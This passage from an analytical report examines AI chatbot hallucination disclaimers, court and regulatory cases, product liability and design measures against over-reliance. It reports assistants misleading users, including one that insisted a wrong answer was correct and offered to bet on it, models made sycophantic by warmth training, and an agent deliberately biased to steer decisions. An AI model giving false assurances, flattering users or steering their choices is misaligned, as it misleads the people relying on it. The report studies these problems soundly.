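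The law at issue in the Italian Competition Authority's DeepSeek case forbids unfair commercial practices, including leaving out information that a consumer needs for a "commercial decision". Because DeepSeek's chatbot was free, the Authority had to explain what commercial decision its users were making. The notice opening the case, printed in the Authority's *Bollettino N. 23* (2025), treats the choice of DeepSeek over its competitors as such a decision. It cites Italian rulings that protect consumers even when they pay nothing, including one which reasoned that a free service can still "hook" a customer. According to the notice, people who had not heard of hallucinations would choose DeepSeek in the mistaken belief that they could rely on it fully, and might then make other decisions, about health, money or the law, in the same belief. The point about these other decisions comes close to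 a concern with influence, although it covers only influence through errors.

DeepSeek's chat window carried a notice, "AI-generated, for reference only". The Authority considered this too generic to tell an average consumer that an answer might be invented. The notice also appeared only in English, even when the conversation was in Italian. The terms of use described the risk of errors more openly and made users solely responsible for the consequences of relying on an answer. But the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and click a link to read them.

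The new notices are in Italian. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, gives translations, which the table follows closely.

| Service | New notice | Place |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies" | Permanently below the text box, and on the sign-up page |
| DeepSeek, sensitive topics | "This response is AI-generated. Check its accuracy" | Inside medical, legal and financial answers |
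| Mistral's Le Chat, website | "Le Chat may make errors. Check the responses. Learn more" | Permanently in the chat window |
| Mistral's Le Chat, app | "Possible errors in responses. Learn more" | Permanently in the chat window |
| Nova AI | "AI responses may not be accurate. Make sure to verify the information is correct" | In the chat window and on the sign-up page |

DeepSeek's extra notice on sensitive answers is a smaller change than it looks, because the company said it already showed the notice "This response is AI generated, for reference only" on those answers (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). The new version is in Italian and tells people to check. It appears based on the topic, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong, so a sound answer about tax carries the same notice as an invented one.

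DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering poor material out of its training data, training the model on specially written questions and answers, penalising invented statements during training, and prioritising authoritative sources in web searches. However, the commitments it filed describe several of these steps as already done and set no target for the error rate (DeepSeek, 2025). PPC Land notes that the company must report that it has carried out the measures, but not that errors have fallen. The Authority welcomed the promise but considered the new notices and translated terms enough to meet its objection without it.

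### How the Authority judged the notices

The Authority called the new DeepSeek banner effective because of its wording and language, its colour and font size, and its link to the terms of use. It thought the word "always" made the message stronger. The commitments did not require anyone to test whether Italians read the banner or whether those who read it check more answers. The banner is worded much like the ChatGPT notice, which made no detectable difference to the medical students who saw it.

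Telling users to "always" check answers may even make the advice worse, because checking every answer is rarely worth it, and a user who sensibly ignores the instruction for a pasta recipe gets into the habit of ignoring it. The Mistral app shows that a regulator can accept a warning with no instruction to check. To save space, the app says only that errors are possible. The Italian Competition Authority's (2026) decision on Mistral still describes the text on both the website and the app as a clear invitation to verify the answers.

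In the Authority's defence, it aimed to let consumers choose knowingly whether, when and how to use these services, not to prevent every bad decision. Italians who read no English can learn something from the new DeepSeek notice, unlike the old one. The trials of warnings also provide little evidence about newcomers who first see the notice on the sign-up page, and the Italian measures seem most likely to help those users.

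Mistral had argued that most people already know AI systems hallucinate. If so, a warning that they do would add nothing. The Authority closed the case without ruling on this argument. The argument is only partly convincing, because few people know how often assistants make mistakes or which answers contain them.

The decisions do not bind other companies, as GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out in its summary of the DeepSeek case, but those companies can use them to judge what the Authority is likely to accept. Italy's communications regulator, which believes that such chatbots fall under its own rules, has reserved the right to act separately.

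### When a warning protects the company

A person who sues over a wrong answer usually has to show that they reasonably believed it. A warning can help the company because someone who has read that answers may be false has less reason to believe them without checking.

The best-known case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), did not test what counts as an adequate warning. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that customers could travel first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that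 the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Blanchard and colleagues cite the Air Canada case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. It is weak evidence for that, because the decision mentions no warning that the chatbot might be wrong. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them. The case therefore establishes that correct information elsewhere does not excuse a wrong answer, but it does not settle whether a clear notice beside the chatbot would have changed the outcome. Customers also have more reason to trust an airline's chatbot about the airline's refunds than to trust ChatGPT about them.

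A Georgia judge considered a general-purpose assistant's warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation and lost on three separate grounds.

The first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. The judge held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen repeated disclaimers, and ChatGPT had told him that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began.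 Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. The warnings helped OpenAI here too, because the judge counted them among the company's efforts to prevent mistakes from misleading people. The third was that Walters had no recoverable damages. He had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

The claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* was so weak that the ruling settles little. The law professor Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is no point in bringing any more. But the judge relied on what this particular reader, Riehl, knew and did. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant about a prospective tenant, is wrongly told that she was once convicted of fraud, and lets the flat to someone else. The landlord saw the same notice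 as Riehl, but he believed the answer and acted on it. If a court said no reasonable reader would take that answer as fact, it would be assuming that the notice works, and the experiments give little support for that.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust assistants more. As an assistant becomes more accurate, it becomes more reasonable to believe it, which makes it harder for the company to argue in court that nobody should have.

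A Chinese court specified what a company must disclose in more detail than the Georgia judge did. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a Mr Liang asked a general-purpose assistant about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the assistant insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost in December 2025. The court held that a provider must say that content is AI-generated and might be inaccurate, must put this notice where people will see it, and must give a conspicuous warning when a professional question bears on someone's safety or property. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, which the court considered sufficient.

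The court also required the provider to use the industry's standard technical measures against errors, and it would demand more of services for health care or emotional companionship. It emphasised, too, that Liang had suffered no actual harm. But the ruling does not really address how a specific assurance can undermine a general warning. The provider had warned Liang that answers might be wrong, but the assistant told him that this answer was right and offered to bet on it. Most people would give the assurance more weight, and a well-designed assistant would not have contradicted the warning.

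### The person the answer describes

Walters took no part in the ChatGPT conversation that named him, so no notice could have warned him. This doesn't help him in defamation law, because the harm lies in what the reader believes. European data protection law focuses instead on the person the data describe. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, whether or not a reader believed them.

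The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, filed in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, alongside true details including his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a small notice saying the information may be untrue does not excuse a company for spreading false information about someone.

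These are complaints rather than rulings, but European regulators had already taken a similar view. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, reached the preliminary conclusion that telling ChatGPT users about unreliable output was useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

The companies reasonably reply that a language model has no file on Holmen with a false entry that an engineer could delete, and that blocking every answer about a person would also suppress true information. These limits are a good reason to be realistic about which corrections are possible, but they don't justify accepting a warning instead, because warning the reader does not remove the false accusation against Holmen.

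### Lawyers who filed invented cases

A warning can also shift responsibility to the user. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for citing cases that an AI system made up. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges have treated this as a professional failure to verify the citations and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited several non-existent decisions. He had checked one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. These lawyers had also stood by the invented cases after the other side and the court questioned them.

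Making lawyers responsible for checking citations makes sense. They have training, legal databases and clients who pay them to look things up. A citation either exists or doesn't, and checking takes a few minutes, while an invented one can lose the case. Little of this is true of a patient with a question about a drug, so the lawyers' cases are a poor model for consumers. Penalties have also had limited success in preventing the problem among lawyers, who have kept citing invented cases since the New York fine was reported worldwide, even though they face a penalty that ordinary users don't.

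### Product liability: warn, or make it safer

In product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, courts come closest to asking whether a warning prevents harm. Manufacturers in the United States generally have two separate duties relevant here. They must give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks that users may not know of, and they must design their products safely. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable risk and not using that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe.

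American thinking about how the duty to warn fits with the duty to design safely has changed. The second Restatement of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of the law, said that a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it. Its 1998 successor on product liability rejected that approach. It said a company that can reasonably design out a risk, for example by putting a guard on a saw, should do so rather than settle for a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. The reason given was that people may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow the warning.

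The numbers invented earlier for Ruth's share options show how large the difference can be. A very effective warning raised the proportion of people who avoided a given error from 10.8%, with no warning, to 16.2%. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers about medicine doses, 1% of them are wrong, and everyone who acts on a wrong answer loses €200.

| Measure | Wrong answers | People who act on them | Total loss |
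|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 8,920 | €1,784,000 |
| Very effective warning | 10,000 | 8,380 | €1,676,000 |
| Half as many errors | 5,000 | 4,460 | €892,000 |
| Both | 5,000 | 4,190 | €838,000 |

The warning costs almost nothing and saves €108,000, so the company should give it. With the warning, halving the errors would save another €838,000. If that improvement costs €300,000, a company that only gives the warning has a weak case for calling its design reasonable. If the improvement costs €3 million, or makes the assistant useless for other questions, the company's case is much stronger. A plaintiff would have to show that the better design was feasible, which is difficult for outsiders who can't inspect the model.

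The design duty is also an answer to Mistral's argument about common knowledge. Manufacturers generally do not have to warn people about obvious dangers, but common knowledge of a danger does not excuse a bad design.

Courts have not settled whether an assistant is a product. The Hangzhou court held that it is a service because its output has no stable, inspectable standard of quality, so the court required proof of fault. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion app, to proceed only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction will be hard to apply to an assistant because its design shows mainly in what it writes.

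### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has settled part of this question with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

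The directive treats warnings much as the 1998 Restatement does. The way a company presents a product, including its instructions and labels, helps determine how much safety people are entitled to expect. But the preamble states that warnings cannot by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A clause like DeepSeek's, under which users alone bear the consequences of relying on an answer, would therefore be no defence to a claim under the directive.

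Member states have to write the directive into their national laws by 9 December 2026. A person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so if a parliament is late, an injured user has to rely on the existing national rules until the new law is in place.

Even where it is in force, the directive may not cover a bad answer, because its preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column on joint pain. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the paper it was printed on. An AI company could argue that an assistant's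 answer is likewise separate from the software. The injured user could reply that the newspaper did not compose the advice, whereas an assistant's main function is to compose answers, so a tendency to invent doses is a defect in the software itself. The user's argument seems better, but the courts will have to decide.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, chiefly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover financial loss alone. If Ruth lived in Milan instead of Leeds and took the job because the assistant gave the wrong date for her share options, she could not claim the lost money under the directive. She would struggle even to identify a defect if every fact was right but the reply favoured Bristol.

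## What changes to assistants protect judgement better than a warning?

A court that asks whether a company could reasonably have built a safer assistant needs to know which changes make one safer. Designers can change the interface, developers can change the model, and employers or teachers can change how people use both. Most measures researchers have tested help people catch errors, and fewer would help with a judgement call like Ruth's, where there is no error to catch.

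### Links, explanations and flags

An assistant that links to the exact clause or page might reduce the cost of checking its answers, which a warning does not do. If a check costs $2 and detects 60% of errors, and acting on an error costs $100, checking saves money only when more than 3.3% of answers are wrong. If the link cut the cost of a check to 50 cents, checking would save money whenever more than about 0.8% are wrong.

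Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations were among the features with more reliable effects. In an experiment they review, Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, unless the explanation visibly contradicted itself. People also rated explained answers as better and asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports a similar risk among clinicians, who defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate.

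Explanations can help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, where an explanation can show a route that the user follows by eye. Most explanations that assistants give don't make checking that easy. If an assistant gives Ruth three paragraphs on why her options become hers after one year, she has more to read and still has to open the contract to check.

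Links to sources have limits too. Many websites gave the wrong year for the first recognition of internet access as a human right, so a link to one of them would have confirmed the error. The assistant also chooses which pages to link, so an answer can be one-sided even if every link in it is sound.

A second approach is to mark the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. Bo and colleagues highlighted words that the model had generated with low confidence. Of their three changes to the advice, highlighting had the least effect on people's reliance on it, and it lowered their opinion of the advice. Yet Spatharioti and colleagues found that coloured highlighting helped people notice wrong figures when they used a language model to choose a car. Differences between the tasks may explain these results. A car's boot size is a single fact that a shopper can look up. In a logical argument,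 a model may have low confidence in the choice between "large" and "big" but high confidence in the conclusion, and the highlighting still marks the word.

The best result for a targeted signal comes from a trial with doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy score with a coloured traffic light. The light was based on ratings from three models from different families. Reviewers who did not know the physicians' groups scored this group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This group saw both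 cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The traffic light has an advantage over the standard warning because it varies from answer to answer. But half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a good assistant gets wrong. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half the answers are wrong, 89% of red lights mark a real error. When 2% are wrong, 1,000 answers produce 16 red lights on the 20 wrong answers and 98 on the 980 right ones, so only 14% of red lights mark a real error. The light is still worth having at the prices used above.

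| What the user checks, per 1,000 answers | Cost of checks | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | $2,000 | 12 | $1,200 | −$800 |
| Only the 114 answers with a red light | $228 | 9.6 | $960 | +$732 |

This assumes that people keep checking even though six in seven red lights are false alarms. It also assumes that the rating models do not share the assistant's mistakes. The rating models had no particular reason to share errors that researchers planted, but models that learned from the same false web page might all approve the same false answer. On a judgement call, three models with the same lean would give Ruth a green light.

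Designers can also tell people in advance where a system tends to fail. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues count among the more promising, Cabrera and colleagues gave 225 people descriptions of an AI's typical mistakes in spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions helped people catch the AI's errors and follow its advice where it was strong. This works for a system with one job and stable weaknesses. A general-purpose assistant would need a great many of these descriptions, and each new model might make some of them false. A company could still write a few for common uses, such as "often misreads tables in scanned documents", and show each one only when it applies.

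### Making people think before they read

Friction is a deliberate step in an interface that makes the user pause or think before accepting an answer. Researchers call it a cognitive forcing function when it is meant to interrupt a quick judgement and prompt a slower one. The classic test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which predates ChatGPT. In it, 199 people chose a replacement ingredient to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one version, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked.

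These steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, though the second group may need the protection more.

Bo and colleagues tested a newer form of friction, in which GPT-4o's advice gave the reasoning but left the reader to work out the answer. People became better at sticking with their own judgement when they should, in both the LSAT and the jar tasks, but they needed significantly more time. Everyone had already answered alone, which is another kind of friction, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the new kind to that one. Bo and colleagues conclude that measures like these mostly reduce reliance in general, and that people miss some good advice as well as avoiding bad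 advice.

How much that matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose a step that adds friction makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept advice that contradicts their first answer, whether the advice is right or wrong. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, the gains and losses balance. If only 5% is wrong, in 1,000 such cases the step saves people from 5 wrong answers and makes them reject 95 right ones. To break even, it would have to reduce acceptance of wrong advice 19 times as much as acceptance of right advice, if both mistakes are equally harmful. The error rate in these cases would usually be higher than the assistant's average, because disagreement is a sign of a possible error. Friction therefore suits decisions where acting on a wrong answer is much worse than missing a right one, such as changing the dose of a medicine.

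This arithmetic doesn't apply to judgement calls, because neither option is an error. Asking for the user's view first could help with them, since in most of the farming cooperative decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had formed one. But this would protect judgement only partly at best, because analysts who had already taken a side still switched more than half the time when the agent disagreed.

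Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, want assistants to go further by having several AI agents argue for different conclusions, one of them as a devil's advocate, and making the user decide between them. The agents should run on different models, they argue, because copies of one model would produce only a pseudo-debate. The idea is attractive for a question like Ruth's, but the paper includes no trial of it with users. Xu and colleagues also distinguish useful friction from friction caused by clutter and delay, which makes people abandon the task. A designer can't always tell in advance which kind she has built. People who abandon a slow assistant may think the question through alone or ask a faster one.

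Researchers are not giving friction much attention. Xu and colleagues used an automated classifier on 1,223 papers about how people interact with AI, and it classified 67.3% of those from early 2026 as trying to make AI as effortless as possible. The share defending human control of the thinking fell from 19.1% in 2025 to 13.1% in early 2026.

### Changing what the model writes

Changes to the model reach every user, including those who never read a label or click a link. The clearest candidate is reducing sycophancy, because flattering advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel and labels did little to prevent this effect. An experiment published in *Nature* suggests that companies may cause some sycophancy by accident when they make their models friendlier.

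In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question.

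Ibrahim and colleagues checked this result in several ways. Warm replies were shorter, but that accounted for little of the difference. They also gave three of the models the same training with cold, direct replies, and those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Warmth therefore probably caused the extra errors, although the two sets of replies may have differed in other ways. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

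The models are old, and the researchers tested their answers but not whether those answers misled anyone. The experiment also doesn't show that a warm model has to be inaccurate. The researchers trained for warmth alone, but a developer could reward accuracy at the same time, or add sad and mistaken users to its tests. Companies adjust tone often enough to have chances to do this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that GPT-5.2 Instant was made more conversational in January 2026 and "more measured and grounded in tone" in February.

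A model could also answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that ordinary scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, the expected score from answering with probability *p* of being right is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%. A developer who trains and tests with that rule therefore favours "I don't know" when the model's chance of being right is lower than that.

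People respond to such admissions, at least when the wording is personal. In another experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search engine. When answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Admissions like these might also restore some of the caution that people lost in the film-trivia experiments. However, they make the assistant less useful whenever the doubtful answer is right, and an assistant that expresses doubt everywhere is in effect repeating the standard warning.

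For judgement calls, the most direct change is for the assistant to present rival options with the case for each. This might have helped the analysts in the cooperative trial who accepted the agent's option without asking about others. No group in that trial had an agent that set out both sides, so it can't show how much this would have reduced the agent's influence. But in the separate test on social media, an even-handed assistant moved opinion less than a positive one. Instructions to the model can also widen the range of options. Behavioural Insights Ltd cites research in which a model first listed 100 ideas, then made them bolder and more different, and then described them. This brought the diversity of its ideas close to that of groups of people. For a question about a job, a model that privately generates twenty answers and shows the four most different would be less likely to offer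 only yes and no.

An assistant can also ask questions before it advises. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers support people's long-term competence, and criticise current systems for giving complete answers and almost never refusing. Their best evidence for this is only suggestive, because it comes from people who had chosen to ask for hints. Coaching does not guarantee lasting competence. Behavioural Insights Ltd cites laboratory experiments with more than 1,000 people, some of whom used a model that gave answers and others a model that coached them. Help from a model raised creativity temporarily, but unaided performance could dip afterwards.

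### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour, and both sets of rules cover users' independent thinking. OpenAI's rules are called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and that the norms include avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The latest update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

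OpenAI promises never to use system messages (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The farming cooperative researchers used such an instruction to bias their agent. The promise does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so a bank's or airline's assistant could run on the same model without that protection.

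Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to preserve people's epistemic autonomy, meaning their ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves. It accepts some reliance, since someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming. Under the constitution, whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. That standard is sensible, but a model can seldom apply it with confidence, because it would have to guess from a few lines of text whether a user would be glad, a year later, that it had decided for them.

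Both companies concede that their models do not always follow the rules. OpenAI usually writes its rules to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested compliance with 225 clauses of the Model Spec in 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The highest of the three rates therefore went to the grader's own replies. This doesn't prove bias, and the researchers checked the marking guidance against human labels, but a grader from another company would be more convincing. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are simple and the scores don't reflect which rules matter most.

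*SpecEval* (2025), a similar audit by outsiders, tested 16 now-superseded models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, again with models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some of the rules that matter most for influence, including those on political manipulation and on advice in regulated fields. The two averages do not show which model behaves better, because each model was scored against its own developer's rules.

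Tests that grade one reply at a time also miss an assistant's tendency to favour one option in judgement calls. An assistant could recommend Bristol in 90 of 100 conversations that state the same facts and still get a 7 from the grader for every reply.

### Training users and setting rules at work

The physicians who did better with the traffic light had all been trained in AI, but an earlier trial showed that training alone left physicians vulnerable to the assistant's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes that trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's original recommendations, and the other half could consult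 a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

Physicians with the error-free set scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases in the flawed set contained an error, so if the other cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. The share of correct first-choice diagnoses was also lower with the flawed set, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

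The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It does show that a large effect remained after 20 hours of instruction, far more than most users will get, even though the physicians knew the subject and could refuse the advice. Training can even backfire if it teaches people to get more out of a system without teaching them when to stop using it. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had chosen to be beyond its abilities. Consultants who had first been trained to write prompts got the task right less often than those who had not.

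Training may do more to help people benefit from good advice than to protect them from bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 alone did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning in one trial, and that other work suggests larger benefits when the tool comes with training. A course could therefore raise average performance while leaving people just as exposed to the occasional bad answer.

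Workplaces can set rules about when staff use an assistant. *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, the internal policy of GPAI Policy Lab, an organisation that works on AI policy, lets staff ask an AI for the arguments on each side of a question, but not whether their position is morally defensible or who is right in a disagreement. Staff must reason for themselves before bringing an AI into an analysis. They must stop after 90 minutes with an AI on a single high-stakes topic without talking to a human. The policy also lists warning signs for colleagues to watch for, such as reports that stay just as good while their writers get worse at defending them aloud.

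That last sign is perhaps the most useful, since a manager can check it in any meeting. The rule about reasoning first turns Buçinca's forcing step into an office habit. The other rules rest on the writer's judgement that too much caution does less harm than too little, and the organisation has published no test of them. Readers of the policy raised fair objections. One had given Claude a frustrating conversation with a friend, with the friend's permission, and Claude helped show where they were misunderstanding each other. The same reader, or another, pointed out that drafting an argument, asking an AI to criticise it and redrafting can easily take more than 90 minutes and do nothing but good. An employer can adjust such rules as it learns, and staff agree to them as part of a job, but neither applies to someone at home with a question about her own life.

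### Ruth's question under two designs

Suppose Ruth's assistant still answers at once, but annotates its answer. Every figure about rents and tax has a link. The assistant first told her that her share options become hers after one year, but this time it says it can't tell from what she typed and asks her to paste in the clause. It lists five choices, including a later start date and three days a week from Leeds. Then it recommends accepting, and adds that this ranks money and interesting work above living near her father, and that the opposite ranking would reverse the advice. She reads the answer in five minutes, opens the contract and finds that the share options become hers after four years.

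A second assistant interviews her, asking which way she is leaning and why, what a bad week in Bristol would look like, and who would take her father to his appointments. It raises the best objection to her preference and gives its own opinion only if she asks. After twenty minutes she may notice that she has mentioned her father in every answer. She would have learned the same thing from the evening with pen and paper.

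The interview has risks. An assistant that begins with her boredom will probably get a different conversation from one that begins with her father, so the questions themselves can steer her. She may feel some need to defend her answer after typing "I think I'll take it" late at night. If she has to reply by Friday, she may switch to an assistant that just answers. The interview would have corrected the date only if a question happened to send her to the contract.

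The annotated answer is the better default because it corrects errors for people in a hurry and shows them the ranking behind the advice. The interview is worth offering to anyone who wants it. This is a judgement from separate pieces of evidence, and nobody appears to have compared two such designs on a decision of this kind. Researchers could do so with the coin-flip method by giving both designs a random lean, measuring how much it affects users' decisions, and asking months later who regretted the choice.

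### What the measures cost the companies

Companies will adopt some of these measures without pressure because customers want them. Other measures make the product slower or less pleasant. Few companies publish comparisons showing how much each measure earns or loses, so the table gives reasoned guesses.

| Measure | What the provider may lose | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Users who leave to read the source | Trust, and customers who need to document their work |
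| Traffic light from other models | The cost of several more model runs per answer | Sales to hospitals and firms that bear the cost of errors |
| User's own answer first | Impatient users | Students and schools |
| Less sycophancy | Users who return because they feel validated | Fewer scandals and better advice |
| Admitting ignorance | Users who prefer a rival's confident guess | A reputation for being right when it does answer |
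| Rival options and questions | Speed | Users with large decisions to make |

OpenAI's release notes show pressure both for and against changes that protect users' judgement. In January 2026 the company reduced the default time its reasoning model spends on an answer because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". In March it announced an update to reduce caveats that interrupt conversation, including some it considered unnecessary. Two weeks later it was also cutting teasers such as "You'll never believe". These might have kept people chatting, so OpenAI does not seem to care only about time on the site.

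Sycophancy is the hardest problem to fix commercially because the people it misleads are satisfied customers. A company that removes the flattery immediately loses ratings and return visits, while the benefit goes mostly to the user's friends and relatives, who are not its customers. When the problem is errors, business buyers can partly correct these incentives. A hospital that pays for a misdiagnosis has reason to pay for a traffic light, and can test one before buying it. Ruth has no comparable way to shop for an assistant that flatters her less.

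Whether friction drives users away also depends on what competitors do. If one assistant makes Ruth give her own view first and the others don't, she can switch in seconds. If she does, the company loses a user without protecting her. If all the large assistants did it, she would have less reason to leave.

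## Which existing laws cover influence on users' thinking?

The European Union, China and several American states already have laws on how AI systems may influence people, but their drafters were mostly concerned with things other than general-purpose assistants, such as subliminal techniques, social media or AI companions. Ruth lives in Leeds, where none of these laws apply, so suppose again that she lives in Milan.

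### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI. The ban closest to an assistant's influence, Article 5(1)(a), forbids manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban applies to general-purpose systems and give a manipulative chatbot as an example. Under the guidelines, its provider should take proportionate precautions before release, such as safer design, technical safeguards and more control for users.

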